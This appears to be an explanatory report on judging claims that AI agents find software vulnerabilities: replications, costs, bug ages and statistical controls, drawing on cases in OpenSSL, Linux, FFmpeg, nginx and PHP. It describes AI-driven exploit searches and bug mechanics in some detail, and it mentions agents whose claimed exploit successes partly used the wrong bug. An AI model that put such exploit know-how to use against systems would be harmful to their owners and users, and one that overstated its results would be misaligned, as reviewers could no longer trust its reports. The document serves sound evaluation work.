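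AISLE's 100 percent is its share of the vulnerabilities in one release, not of all the vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, so it does not measure recall. If OpenSSL had 200 undiscovered vulnerabilities in January, AISLE would have found 6 percent of them, and its share of the release would still have been 100 percent as long as nobody else reported any. The share also depends on when findings are published. AISLE began its analysis in August 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that the January release combined all of its remaining findings.

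AISLE's share varies somewhat with which vulnerabilities are counted. The statement on Schneier on Security also claims that AISLE found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with a 2025 CVE number. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* gives three of four for the September 2025 release and five of seven for April 2026. Over all three releases, AISLE found 20 of 23, or 87 percent. That is a remarkable share for one company in a library that so many people examine, and it is a better summary than the one release in which AISLE found everything. The figure compares AISLE with everyone else who reported bugs to OpenSSL in those months, whatever their budgets, and does not cover false reports, failed runs or bugs that nobody found.

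### What a report of a search should include

According to OpenAI's account of its Linux search, agents first narrowed the kernel's more than 40 million lines of code to the roughly 7 percent that mattered for security and that users with few privileges could reach. A second group of agents found 2,308 possible bugs there in 12 hours, and the system reproduced 1,724 of them in another 30 hours. Other agents then turned the most promising into 1,169 working exploits for 948 different bugs. Model fees came to $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 bugs.

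Because OpenAI counted exploits, its total excludes real bugs that the agents could not turn into an attack. OpenAI also had to check that each exploit used the assigned bug. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but reviewers found that 20 of them used a different unknown bug.

| Search | Target | Candidates or runs | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenBSD | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings |
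| OpenAI | About 7% of the Linux kernel | 2,308 possible bugs | $1,213,430 | 948 exploitable bugs |
| Forescout | 10 network stacks | 362 initial findings | $1,200 to $2,300, plus about 80 hours of validation | 99 confirmed bugs, including 33 of 82 known ones |

The last column cannot be used to rank the three systems, because their targets and their definitions of a result differ. The other columns show what each result required. A report should also list the targets where the search found nothing. If a system has a 5 percent chance of making an impressive find in any one library, a developer who tries 40 libraries has an 87 percent chance of at least one such find. Readers who hear only about the successes will think the system is far more reliable than it is.

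For each target, readers need to know how many runs there were, including failed ones, and how the evaluator divided them among files. They also need the full cost, including the time people spent on validation, and the number of reports that were false, duplicate or already known. The description of human help should cover the choice of targets, the prompt, any rules based on earlier bugs, and any guidance during the search. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all the vulnerabilities they found came from runs in which nobody intervened after the first prompt, but people had designed the procedure and chosen the software.

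Developers often have good reason to withhold the details of a bug. In April 2026, over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. Anthropic can later use these short codes to prove that it had the reports at the time. The number of runs, the cost and the failures would help an attacker very little, so a developer can publish them at once. Before a search begins, it could also publish a hash of its list of targets and its budget, then publish the list itself once the bugs are fixed. Outsiders could then check that it had not left out the targets where it found nothing.

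## Whether other tools can find the same bugs

Even a complete account of a search, including its cost and failures, doesn't show whether another tool would have found the same bugs. Developers who present a find as proof of capability usually assume that other tools would have missed it. They reason that years of fuzzing and review have removed the easy bugs from well-known software, so a system that finds another must be more capable than earlier tools.

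### How much one find is worth

A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of this argument:

ratio = (chance of the find if the system is better than earlier tools) / (chance of the find if it is not)

After the find, the odds that the system is better equal the earlier odds times this ratio. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence that the system is better. A ratio of 1 means the find was equally likely whether or not the system is better, so it isn't evidence either way.

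In a hypothetical library that ordinary tools have searched for years, the ten remaining bugs are ones those tools rarely find. An ordinary tool has a 1 percent chance of finding each bug, and a better tool has a 20 percent chance. If nobody had searched the library with such tools before, the easy bugs would still be there, and the chances per bug would be 30 percent for the ordinary tool and 50 percent for the better one.

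| Earlier searches of this kind | Ordinary tool finds at least one bug | Better tool finds at least one bug | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89.3% | 9.3 |
| None | 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97.2% | 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9% | 1.03 |

Someone who began with even odds would give the system a 90 percent chance of being better in the first case and a 51 percent chance in the second. In the second case, the better tool would find five bugs on average and the ordinary one three, but an announcement of a single impressive find does not show that difference.

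Whether code counts as already searched depends on the claim. If fuzzers have tested a library for ten years but no language model has read it, a bug that an agent finds there may be good evidence that the agent can do something those fuzzers cannot. It is hardly any evidence that the agent's model is better than other language models, because none of the others has been tried on that library. Evaluators can run another tool on the same version of the code to see what it finds, rather than guess.

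### Fuzzing for a bug after an agent has found it

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep team tested whether other tools could find a memory error that its agent had found in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now long out of date. It received recent changes to SQLite's code and looked for related bugs that the developers might have left unfixed.

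The bug was in a SQLite extension that generates series of numbers. SQLite refers to a table's columns by number and uses −1 for a special column that holds the row number. One function did not handle the −1, so a one-line query about a row number made it write to memory before the start of an array.

SQLite's regular fuzzing could not have found this bug. OSS-Fuzz built its harness without the extension, and a second harness contained an older version of the function, without the bug. There was a setup for fuzzing the program that Big Sleep tested, but hardly anybody seemed to use it. The faulty code had also not yet appeared in an official release, so SQLite's years of testing don't make the find more impressive.

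The team then ran AFL on SQLite's command-line program, after checking that the seeds contained the two keywords needed in the query that causes the crash. AFL did not find the bug in 150 CPU-hours, and code coverage was a poor guide to finding it. The team also tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, and concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if a seed was already very similar to the crashing query.

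This control is useful but small. OSS-Fuzz would use 150 CPU-hours in five hours if it ran on 30 processor cores per harness, the number Gaynor measured for ImageMagick. AFL is also badly suited to SQL, because most mutated queries are invalid and SQLite rejects them at once. The team pointed this out and thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as its agent. The experiment therefore shows that the agent found a bug that AFL did not find when run in the documented way for a few days' worth of computing.

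The reviewers of the AI Cyber Challenge later ran a larger control of this kind. The teams found 22 bugs that plain fuzzing missed, which is evidence in the agents' favor, but most of the contest's bugs were planted. Carlini and colleagues give no comparable result for the natural bug that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD's SACK code.

### Small models and one faulty function

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, other companies tried to reproduce its published bug findings with cheaper models. AISLE and Xint reported the most detailed attempts. Both sell AI systems for finding bugs, so they benefit if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model.

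In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports the first test by AISLE, the company he founded. The test used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's NFS server, which shares files over a network. The flaw resembles the one in the note parser. A function copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space that holds 96. AISLE gave eight models only this function, told them the data came from the network, and asked about vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw with a single request, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

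The SACK bug was harder to find, even though the prompts could include hints, such as a suggestion to consider numbers that wrap around. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole chain of errors. Qwen3 32B detected the FreeBSD flaw but labeled the SACK code robust.

Chase Brower, a reader, then gave the corrected FreeBSD function to one of the small models, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this check with more models and published the results. Together, the six models with a full set of runs flagged the faulty function in 18 of 18 runs and the corrected one in 12 of 18, so an alarm was only 1.5 times as likely on the faulty function as on the corrected one. If one function in 1,000 has such a bug, scanning 1,000 functions at these rates would produce one true alarm and about 666 false ones. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but it had just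 three runs on the corrected function. A model with a 63 percent false alarm rate would still have a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms in three runs.

Xint's researchers objected that AISLE had tested the easiest step. They argued that the hard parts are choosing which of thousands of files to examine and telling the real flaw from hundreds of theoretical ones. Fort agrees that his results are an upper limit on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search. But he replies that a well-designed scaffold also narrows down the code before a model assesses it, as Anthropic's did by ranking files and assigning each agent one to focus on.

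*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie published on Schneier on Security, says that human reviewers agreed with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports, but that nobody outside Anthropic knows how often the model flagged sound code. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the small models raise more false alarms than Mythos Preview. AISLE's test shows that many models can recognize the FreeBSD flaw when somebody points them to it, but not whether they would have found it on their own.

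### From a file to a whole kernel

AISLE's second test gave the models more code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that passes a complete file to a model, then has a model review each finding several times to remove false alarms. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in its 1,653-line file in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in the corrected file in only 1 of 18. An alarm was now 13 times as likely when the bug was there, but this ratio is very uncertain because it is based on one false alarm. The ratio also seems to count only alarms about this flaw, so a model could have reported other, imaginary flaws in the corrected file without penalty.

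AISLE then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, on the whole FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and reported several new bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer soon confirmed at least one of them. The model fees for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and the tests of the six models totaled less than $100.

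The kernel scan is good evidence that a very cheap model can find new bugs in a large and important program. But AISLE doesn't report where the NFS flaw would have ranked among the hundreds of findings, so a reviewer who stopped after the first 40 might never have seen it. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's larger system had found earlier, and some went undetected by all six models.

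### Older models in the right subsystem

In *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, Becker and Martin (2026) tested Xint Code, a product of Theori, the security company that came third in the AI Cyber Challenge. Xint Code used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both already on sale. In each of four projects, Becker and Martin pointed it at the part that contained a bug Anthropic had published, using a version from before the bug was fixed. In OpenBSD, this part was the core networking code, about 29,000 lines. They report that nobody selected functions, wrote prompts for particular kinds of flaw or intervened during the scan.

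The system found the FreeBSD flaw, the SACK bug and a 16-year-old bug in the video program FFmpeg. It also found a bug in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, that was probably the same one Anthropic found. It reported twelve other bugs, five in OpenBSD and seven in FFmpeg.

This is much better evidence than AISLE's first test was that the SACK bug could be found without Mythos Preview. The models had to pick out the faulty function themselves, and a correct answer involved the same reasoning about wrapped numbers. But choosing the subsystem for them revealed part of the answer, whereas Anthropic's agents had searched OpenBSD more widely. Becker and Martin also did not run the system on corrected code, so outsiders cannot tell how often it would have reported the four bugs after they were fixed. Their summary rates eleven of the new bugs as high severity and one as medium, but their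 detailed list rates nine as high and three as medium.

### Why a failed replication can mislead

If the cheaper models had failed, that would not by itself have shown they were worse than Mythos Preview, because the test bugs came from a list of Mythos Preview's successes. Suppose two equally good models each have a 20 percent chance of finding each of 100 bugs in a single run. The first finds 20, and its developer publishes them. When somebody tries the second model on those 20 bugs, it finds about four and looks five times worse. It would have found about 16 of the other 80, but they are not in the test. Running the first model again on the same 20 bugs would make the comparison fairer, since it would also find only about four.

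Finding bugs that earlier searches left behind does not prove that a tool is more capable, because by that test whoever searched last would always be the most capable. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, says that AISLE searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own scan. According to AISLE, this led to three FreeBSD security advisories for bugs that Anthropic had not reported, and Anthropic also had three advisories in the same release cycle. In FFmpeg, Xint reported seven bugs besides Anthropic's, and AI Central (2026) says that an agent from the company depthfirst found 21 more in June for about $1,000.

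### Several teams, the same flaws

On November 18, 2026, five security teams published flaws in nginx, a web server that runs about a third of all websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX* lists the teams as Wiz, Rapid7, Ikotas Labs, Metnir and Xint. The flaws they had in common were in nginx's support for HTTP/2, which lets a browser and a server exchange many requests over one connection. One dated from 2015 and another from 2020. Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root* (2026) also lists Palo Alto Networks as an independent finder. Xint reported three flaws that the other teams did not. It claims that its system found four of the five "without human guidance", according to iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug*.

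Xint also says that the world's best researchers have fuzzed and audited nginx for two decades. The fuzzing may be weak evidence about the 2015 flaw, because Rapid7's demonstration attack sends about 128 gigabytes of traffic over a single connection, whereas AFL limits an input to 1 megabyte. Reaching the error may take less data than the full attack, but probably far more than a fuzzer normally sends.

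A few months earlier, the security company Calif and then Wiz had also found flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Calif began its audit on July 30 in an OpenAI program that supplies models for checking open-source software. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026) gives the companies' own timelines, in which Calif's researcher Ryan Austin found several routes of attack on August 1 and Wiz found its first flaw on August 19. Reports disagree over whether Wiz found the same flaws as Calif or a related one. The flaws affected nearly every version of PHP from 5.4 onwards, so some of the code was more than a decade old.

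Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wiz, which Google owns, gives most of the credit for its find to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Some of the nginx teams also worked with OpenAI. When teams share a model, their finds are partly repeated runs of one system, so five finders are not five separate confirmations that different models can find the same bugs.

### Better tools or more searching

Near-simultaneous finds are hard to explain if nothing had changed. Suppose that somebody finds flaws like those in PHP at a steady rate of once in ten years. The chance of a second find within 18 days of the first would then be 18 in about 3,650, or 0.5 percent. The rate must have risen. But it has two parts:

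finds per year = searches per year × chance that a search succeeds

A hundredfold increase could come from tools that are a hundred times better, from a hundred times as many searches with tools that are no better, or from ten times as many searches with tools that are ten times better.

There are clear signs that attention had shifted. In June 2026, Luong, Phan and Lam (2026), in *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb*, published an attack that OpenAI's coding agent had found on the HTTP/2 support of nginx and several other servers, so everyone else then knew where to look. Cybernews' *Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX* (2026) repeats Xint's count of nginx security advisories, which lists two new vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 26 in 2026 before the one dating from 2015. Xint takes this as a sign of how fast AI-assisted research finds bugs, though more people searching would have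 the same effect. Calif was looking at PHP because the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had asked for an audit.

Increased attention explains Wiz's find less well. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, summarizing a report in TIME, says a Wiz researcher asked an agent to check whether a weakness in WordPress also affected Drupal, another program for running websites. Eight hours later the agent reported that Drupal was not affected but that PHP itself had a problem. The researcher first thought this was a mistake. Nobody had directed the agent to examine PHP's engine, so extra interest in PHP cannot explain the find, although a growing habit of running agents for hours on web software could.

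Better tools are also part of the reason people search more, because a search that costs a few hundred dollars and needs little attention is easier to run often. Whether a bug was found through a better tool or more searching matters little to software maintainers, who learn of the bug either way. But a claim about a model has to separate the two, because enough mediocre searches will eventually produce a spectacular find.

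### New bugs and difficult bugs

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying flaw since 2024 but could not work out how an attacker would use it or how to fix it. When PHP runs out of memory during a request, it can leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, people had judged some of the issues too complex to exploit. Within weeks, the researchers and their models showed that an outsider could use those issues to take over a server.

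This work would therefore add little to a count of previously unknown bugs, even though it solved a problem that the people who knew the code best had been unable to solve. A new bug in a function that nobody had examined would add to the count, but finding it may take almost no skill. Because a bug's novelty depends on what other people had done before, an evaluator who wants to measure capability has to establish separately how hard the bug was to find, given the code and the tools.

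### Which controls isolate the model

A fair test of two models gives both the same scaffold, code and budget, uses fresh runs for both, and includes corrected versions of the code. Suppose the new model finds a bug in five of ten runs and the old one finds it in none of ten. If the models were equally good and had five successes between them, a split this uneven would happen only about 3 percent of the time.

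| Control | If the other tool finds the bug | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing with a harness that reaches the code | The bug did not require an agent | The agent did better than that fuzzer, with those settings and that budget |
| Another model, given only the faulty function | The other model can recognize the bug | It would probably have missed the bug in a full search as well |
| Another company's system, given the whole project | The bug did not require the first model | The model, the system around it or luck made the difference |
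| An older model in the same scaffold, with equal numbers of fresh runs | The bug is weak evidence for the new model | With enough runs, the new model is better at finding this bug |
| Waiting to see whether independent teams report it | Such tools have improved, or more people are using them | Very little, because nobody knows who else looked |

Anthropic's test on about 7,000 entry points comes closest to isolating the effect of the model. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6, which is evidence of a real difference between the two models. The SACK bug by itself doesn't establish this, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it when run in Xint's system. The replications and the shared discoveries in nginx and PHP support the broader claim that by 2026 many combinations of model and scaffold could find bugs that earlier testing had left in heavily used software.

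## How to assess a claim that a bug went undetected for decades

Companies that announce bugs found by AI often lead with the bug's age, which is the time between the change that introduced the bug and its discovery. An age of 27 years, as with one bug in OpenBSD, doesn't show that experts kept missing the bug, because it's possible that nobody examined the code in that time. The starting date is also often uncertain. A bug that Claude Mythos Preview found in the video program FFmpeg shows how complicated the history behind a bug's age can be.

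### The FFmpeg bug and its three dates

The bug is in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a popular video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into one or more slices. When the decoder smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring block, but it may use them only if both blocks are in the same slice. Carlini and colleagues explain how the check for this goes wrong:

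1. FFmpeg keeps a table with the slice number of each block position. Each entry has 16 bits, so the highest number it can hold is 65,535.
2. FFmpeg first fills the whole table with 65,535, as a marker for positions that no slice has claimed yet.
3. The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice gets the number 65,535.
4. When the decoder processes a block of that slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up a neighbor that does not exist. It finds the marker, which matches the slice's own number, and treats the neighbor as real.
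5. The decoder writes outside the permitted memory and crashes.

Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers never get near the marker.

Developers added the marker with the H.264 decoder in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody restructured the code. Mythos Preview found it in 2026, when the flawed code was 23 years old and the vulnerability was 16. Anthropic uses the lower figure, which better measures how long testers had missed the bug, because there was presumably no crash to find before 2010.

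The bug lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the permitted memory. Carlini and colleagues call it "not a critical severity vulnerability" and say it would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

### What "five million times" means

The best-known figure about this bug comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a program to give other organizations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that automated testing tools "had hit" the faulty line "five million times" without exposing the bug. PiunikaWeb (2026) kept this meaning, reporting that the tools had exercised the line five million times. Retellings that say "five million tests" change the meaning, because one test can execute a line thousands of times.

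The difference could be large. A full-HD video frame has 8,160 blocks, so if the line runs once per block, five million executions take only 613 frames, or about 20 seconds of video. Anthropic's announcement does not identify the line or explain the count. The count may come from a coverage report, which shows how often each line ran when the software replayed the fuzzer's saved inputs.

Five million is also a small number for a fuzzer. In 2017, OSS-Fuzz ran that many inputs on a project every two seconds on average. FFmpeg has had far more testing than this. Google (2014) described more than two years of continuous fuzzing of FFmpeg, at first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000. If the machines ran throughout, that equals at least 1,000 years of fuzzing on a single core, all of it after the 2010 change.

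None of this testing caught the bug because a test can run the faulty line without creating the condition that makes it fail, as in the earlier example of a line that fails on one 32-bit value. The FFmpeg bug is even harder for a fuzzer to trigger. A fuzzer can overwrite a field in a file with the right value by luck, but the slice number is a count, so the file must first contain 65,535 other slices in the same frame. Google began with ordinary media samples, which a fuzzer would have to enlarge enormously. Coverage feedback does little to guide the fuzzer toward adding slices, since the thousandth slice runs much the same branches as the tenth.

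Limits on size and time make success even less likely. AFL's 1-megabyte limit leaves 16 bytes for each of the 65,536 slices. If the slices do not overlap, the frame also needs at least 16.8 million pixels, about twice as many as a 4K video frame, so it is slow to decode.

Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and every human reviewer missed the 16-year-old FFmpeg bug, and that this points to a "qualitative difference" that language models provide. This is convincing for fuzzers, because a reader who notices that the table has 16-bit entries and the counter has 32 bits can work out the rest without decoding millions of videos. The comparison with people is weaker, because nobody knows how many reviewers had read these lines with an overflow in mind. The find also does not set Mythos Preview apart from other models, since Xint's system found the same bug with older models after Xint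 had pointed it to the right part of FFmpeg. Anthropic's search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities in FFmpeg.

### How researchers date a bug

Researchers usually trace a bug back from its fix, as Keller and colleagues did for OSS-Fuzz. The SZZ algorithm automates this by finding when the lines that the fix changed were last edited before the fix.

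The note parser shows how the method can fail. Suppose a programmer wrote the faulty copying line in 2010 and a colleague changed only its indentation in 2018. A simple trace stops at 2018 and makes the bug look eight years younger than it is. Suppose instead that the parser originally copied the text into a 256-byte space, which was large enough for any value of n, and that somebody reduced the space to 16 bytes in 2020. Tracing the copying line dates the bug to 2010, although the parser was safe until 2020. In the FFmpeg bug, too, an old line became dangerous when the code around it changed. If the fix only adds a missing check, there is no old line to trace, and any date the software gives is a guess based on nearby lines.

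These errors can be large. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) used SZZ to calculate a minimum and a maximum lifetime for each of 549 Android vulnerabilities. The minimums averaged 883 days and the maximums 1,350. Sometimes no single date is correct, because a vulnerability can build up over several changes. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, the average is at least four.

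When Linux developers fix a bug, they can add a line beginning with "Fixes:" that names the change that introduced it, which dates the bug. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 of these records. A developer who understands the bug is likely to date it more accurately than an automatic trace would, but only about 28 percent of the kernel changes that mention a fix have such a line. The records go back only to April 2005, when Linux's current version history begins. The oldest bug in Qu's collection is recorded as 20.7 years old, about the age of the history itself, so it may be older.

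Other methods are known to overestimate how long bugs go undetected. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that vulnerabilities go undetected for about four years, but GitHub counted from the oldest version that might be affected. It acknowledges that this figure is probably too high, because security notices often simply list every version up to the fix.

The most careful dates for when bugs were introduced come from people who trace each bug by hand. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, does this for every confirmed vulnerability in the project, and he writes that it takes significant time and effort (*A twenty-five years old curl bug*, daniel.haxx.se, 2024). When an AI developer gives a bug's age, a link to the change that introduced it lets outsiders check the date.

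### How old vulnerabilities usually are

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long vulnerabilities lasted in 11 open-source projects. Because it is hard to pinpoint when a single vulnerability began, its method estimates averages over many. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* gives the overall average as four years, with large differences between projects. Vulnerabilities lasted an average of about two years in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL. A vulnerability that lasted 14 years would therefore be about twice the average for OpenSSL and about seven times the average for Chromium.

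On his codeblog, Kees Cook (2016) dated 556 Linux vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2016. Qu's records cover Linux bugs of all kinds, few of which have a CVE number.

| Bugs | Typical age | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects | Average 4 years | TU Darmstadt |
| 161 vulnerabilities in curl, to December 2024 | Median just over 7 years | daniel.haxx.se |
| 556 vulnerabilities in Linux, 2011 to 2016 | Average about 5 years | codeblog |
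| Linux bugs of all kinds, 2005 to 2025 | Average 2.1 years, median 0.7 | Qu |

People regularly found very old bugs before Mythos Preview existed. About 4 percent of the bugs in Qu's records, or over 5,000, were more than ten years old when developers fixed them. In December 2024, the curl project fixed a vulnerability that had been in its code for 9,039 days, or almost 25 years, beating an earlier record of 8,729 days. In 2026, Stenberg, posting as bagder, announced another record of 24.97 years and said the average age of a curl vulnerability was eight years.

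The records rise partly because the code gets older. In a 2017 post, *keep finding old security problems*, Stenberg notes that the oldest parts of a program age by a year every year, and that better tools keep finding problems that people used to miss. By his count in *curl source code age* (2024), almost 10 percent of curl's code dated from before 2008. Anyone who searches all of curl therefore covers thousands of lines old enough to contain a 16-year-old bug.

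*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* found that the average age of fixed vulnerabilities has been rising, and that introducing fuzzers did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory errors. This is weak evidence against fuzzing because the average includes only vulnerabilities that somebody found. A fuzzer that uncovers a 15-year-old bug raises the average even though it has made the software safer.

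Comparisons between years have a related problem, which statisticians call censoring. Qu points out that a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years. Developers fixed 69 percent of the recorded Linux bugs from 2022 within a year, but none of those from 2010. Qu treats this rise as real progress, and some of it probably is. But developers very likely fixed some bugs from 2010 within a year too. They probably seldom wrote "Fixes:" lines at the time, so the records leave out the bugs that they fixed quickly.

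### Why a thorough search finds old bugs

Suppose programmers add ten bugs a year to a project for twenty years, and testers have a 10 percent chance each year of finding any bug that is still there. After k years of testing, 10 × 0.9ᵏ of one year's bugs remain. The newest bugs have had no testing yet and the oldest have survived 19 years of it, so the total remaining is

10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹) = 100 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 88.

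The number that are 15 or more years old is

10 × (0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁶ + … + 0.9¹⁹) ≈ 8.

These eight bugs are no harder to find than the other 80. Each year, testers had the same 10 percent chance of finding each of the 88, and these eight lasted by luck. If a new search finds 20 of the 88 at random, there is almost a 90 percent chance that at least one is 15 or more years old. The developer can then lead the announcement with the oldest bug.

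Some bugs are much harder to find than others, and they stay undetected longer, which raises the average age of the bugs that remain. Suppose ten new bugs appear each year, and testers have a 50 percent yearly chance of finding each of five of them and a 2 percent chance of finding each of the other five. After twenty years, about 93 bugs remain, 83 of them hard to find, and the average age of all 93 is eight years. The bugs that testers find in the following year have an average age of three years, because most are recent and easy to find. A new search that finds easy and hard bugs equally well will report bugs with an average age of eight years, even if it has no special ability to find old ones.

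Microsoft's 2026 audit of Linux showed a similar contrast. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers searched the kernel with the company's MDASH system and sent 59 bug reports to the Linux developers. The reports led to 33 CVE numbers and 38 accepted fixes. For eight of the bugs, the researchers demonstrated an attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* adds that the work took one researcher and one intern three months. The 59 bugs were over eight years old on average, and three were more than 20 years old. By comparison, the Linux bugs in Qu's records that developers fixed in 2025 were 2.8 years old on average.

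The gap suggests that MDASH found bugs that ordinary development was slow to catch. But the choice of code could explain part of it, since the audit covered only some parts of the kernel. Bugs fixed in 2025 had an average age of 5.2 years in networking code and 1.4 years in graphics code. Microsoft's researchers also chose which findings to report. NewsBreak's *Microsoft Systems Down, Shares Fall After Hours, Planes Grounded, But Microsoft Talks* reports 26,502 raw findings, so the average age describes only a small selection of them.

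Despite these reservations, the average age of all the bugs a search found is more informative than the age of the oldest one. Almost any large search of an old project will find a very old bug, but the average rises only if the search finds many bugs that earlier testing had missed.

### When age is good evidence

A bug's survival can be strong evidence that it was hard to find, provided that people examined the code throughout. Suppose that careful testing has a 30 percent chance per year of finding an easy bug and a 2 percent chance of finding a hard one. The chance that each survives 16 years is

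easy bug: 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.3 percent

hard bug: 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72 percent

The hard bug is therefore more than 200 times as likely to survive. If the careful testing lasted only two of the 16 years, the easy bug has a 49 percent chance of surviving and the hard bug 96 percent, so the hard bug is only about twice as likely to survive. If nobody tested the code, both bugs are certain to survive, and their age is no evidence that they were hard to find.

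A bug's age is evidence that it was hard to find only for the years in which someone used a method that could have found it. FFmpeg's H.264 decoder has had much more attention than most code, but the fuzzing is weak evidence because it had almost no chance of producing the 65,536 slices needed to trigger the bug. The main evidence that the bug was hard to find is that people read and edited the decoder for 16 years without finding it. This evidence is reasonable, since so many programs depend on H.264, but there is no record of how closely those people checked this part of the code.

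Another FFmpeg bug is older but less impressive as a find. It is one of the bugs that depthfirst found, an overflow in code that reads a table of broadcast services, and it dates from 2003. The technology site devtake says it lasted 23 years partly because nobody was looking at that part of FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines.

Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* reports that AI tools are now examining sections of Linux that people rarely revisit, and that many of the findings are low-priority problems in obscure drivers. In April 2026, one developer proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for hardware that hardly anybody still uses. A bug can easily last for decades in a driver with almost no users, because hardly anyone runs into it or has much reason to look for it.

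### Questions to ask about an old bug

- When could the bug first do harm? For FFmpeg this was seven years after the flawed code appeared. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption libraries, starts counting only at the first release that contains the vulnerability, because attackers cannot use it against the library's users before then.

- Who examined the code during that time, and how? The answer should be about the affected function, not just the project.

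- Could any of those tests have triggered the bug? Qu describes a fault in Linux's firewall code that lasted 19 years. It made the kernel keep data that it should have released. The developer who fixed it needed about 20 minutes to reproduce it, running one particular test script over and over. Tests that stop after a few seconds could run for decades without exposing a fault like this.

- How severe is it? Age is a poor guide to this. In Cook's data, Linux vulnerabilities of high severity had an average age of 6.4 years and those of low severity 5.0 years. Java4Shell, a flaw published in November 2026 that can give an attacker control of a server, had been in the code only since January 2023, according to ITPro. The FFmpeg bug is more than four times as old and much less dangerous.

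- Did anyone already know about it? "Undetected" usually means that nobody had reported the bug publicly. GitHub cites an estimate by the research organization RAND that vulnerabilities known only to the hackers who can exploit them typically stay hidden for five years. The maintainers may also have known, as with the PHP flaw that the PHP Foundation had been unable to fix since 2024. And several people may find the same old bug at once. In Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, complains that researchers who run the same AI tools on the same code keep reporting identical bugs, including some that developers had fixed weeks earlier.

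## What maintainers and reviewers confirm

Microsoft's audit of Linux produced 26,502 raw findings and 59 bug reports. A raw finding is a candidate that people have to check before calling it a vulnerability, so a published count is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much checking came before it.

### From candidate to fix

Suppose an agent reports twelve vulnerabilities in a program that uses the note parser. A reviewer runs the input that comes with each report, and three of the inputs do nothing. Four of the other nine reports describe the same missing check on n, so there are six different bugs at most. The maintainers find that one of the six is behavior they have documented, and that two occur only if users damage their own settings files. That leaves three vulnerabilities. The agent rated all three critical, but the maintainers rate one high and two low. A week later, they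 have fixed only the one they rated high. The agent's developer could announce a total of twelve, nine, six, three or one, depending on what it counts.

Anthropic publishes such counts for its scans of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The May figures below are from an Anthropic update and from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November figures are from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard.

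| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
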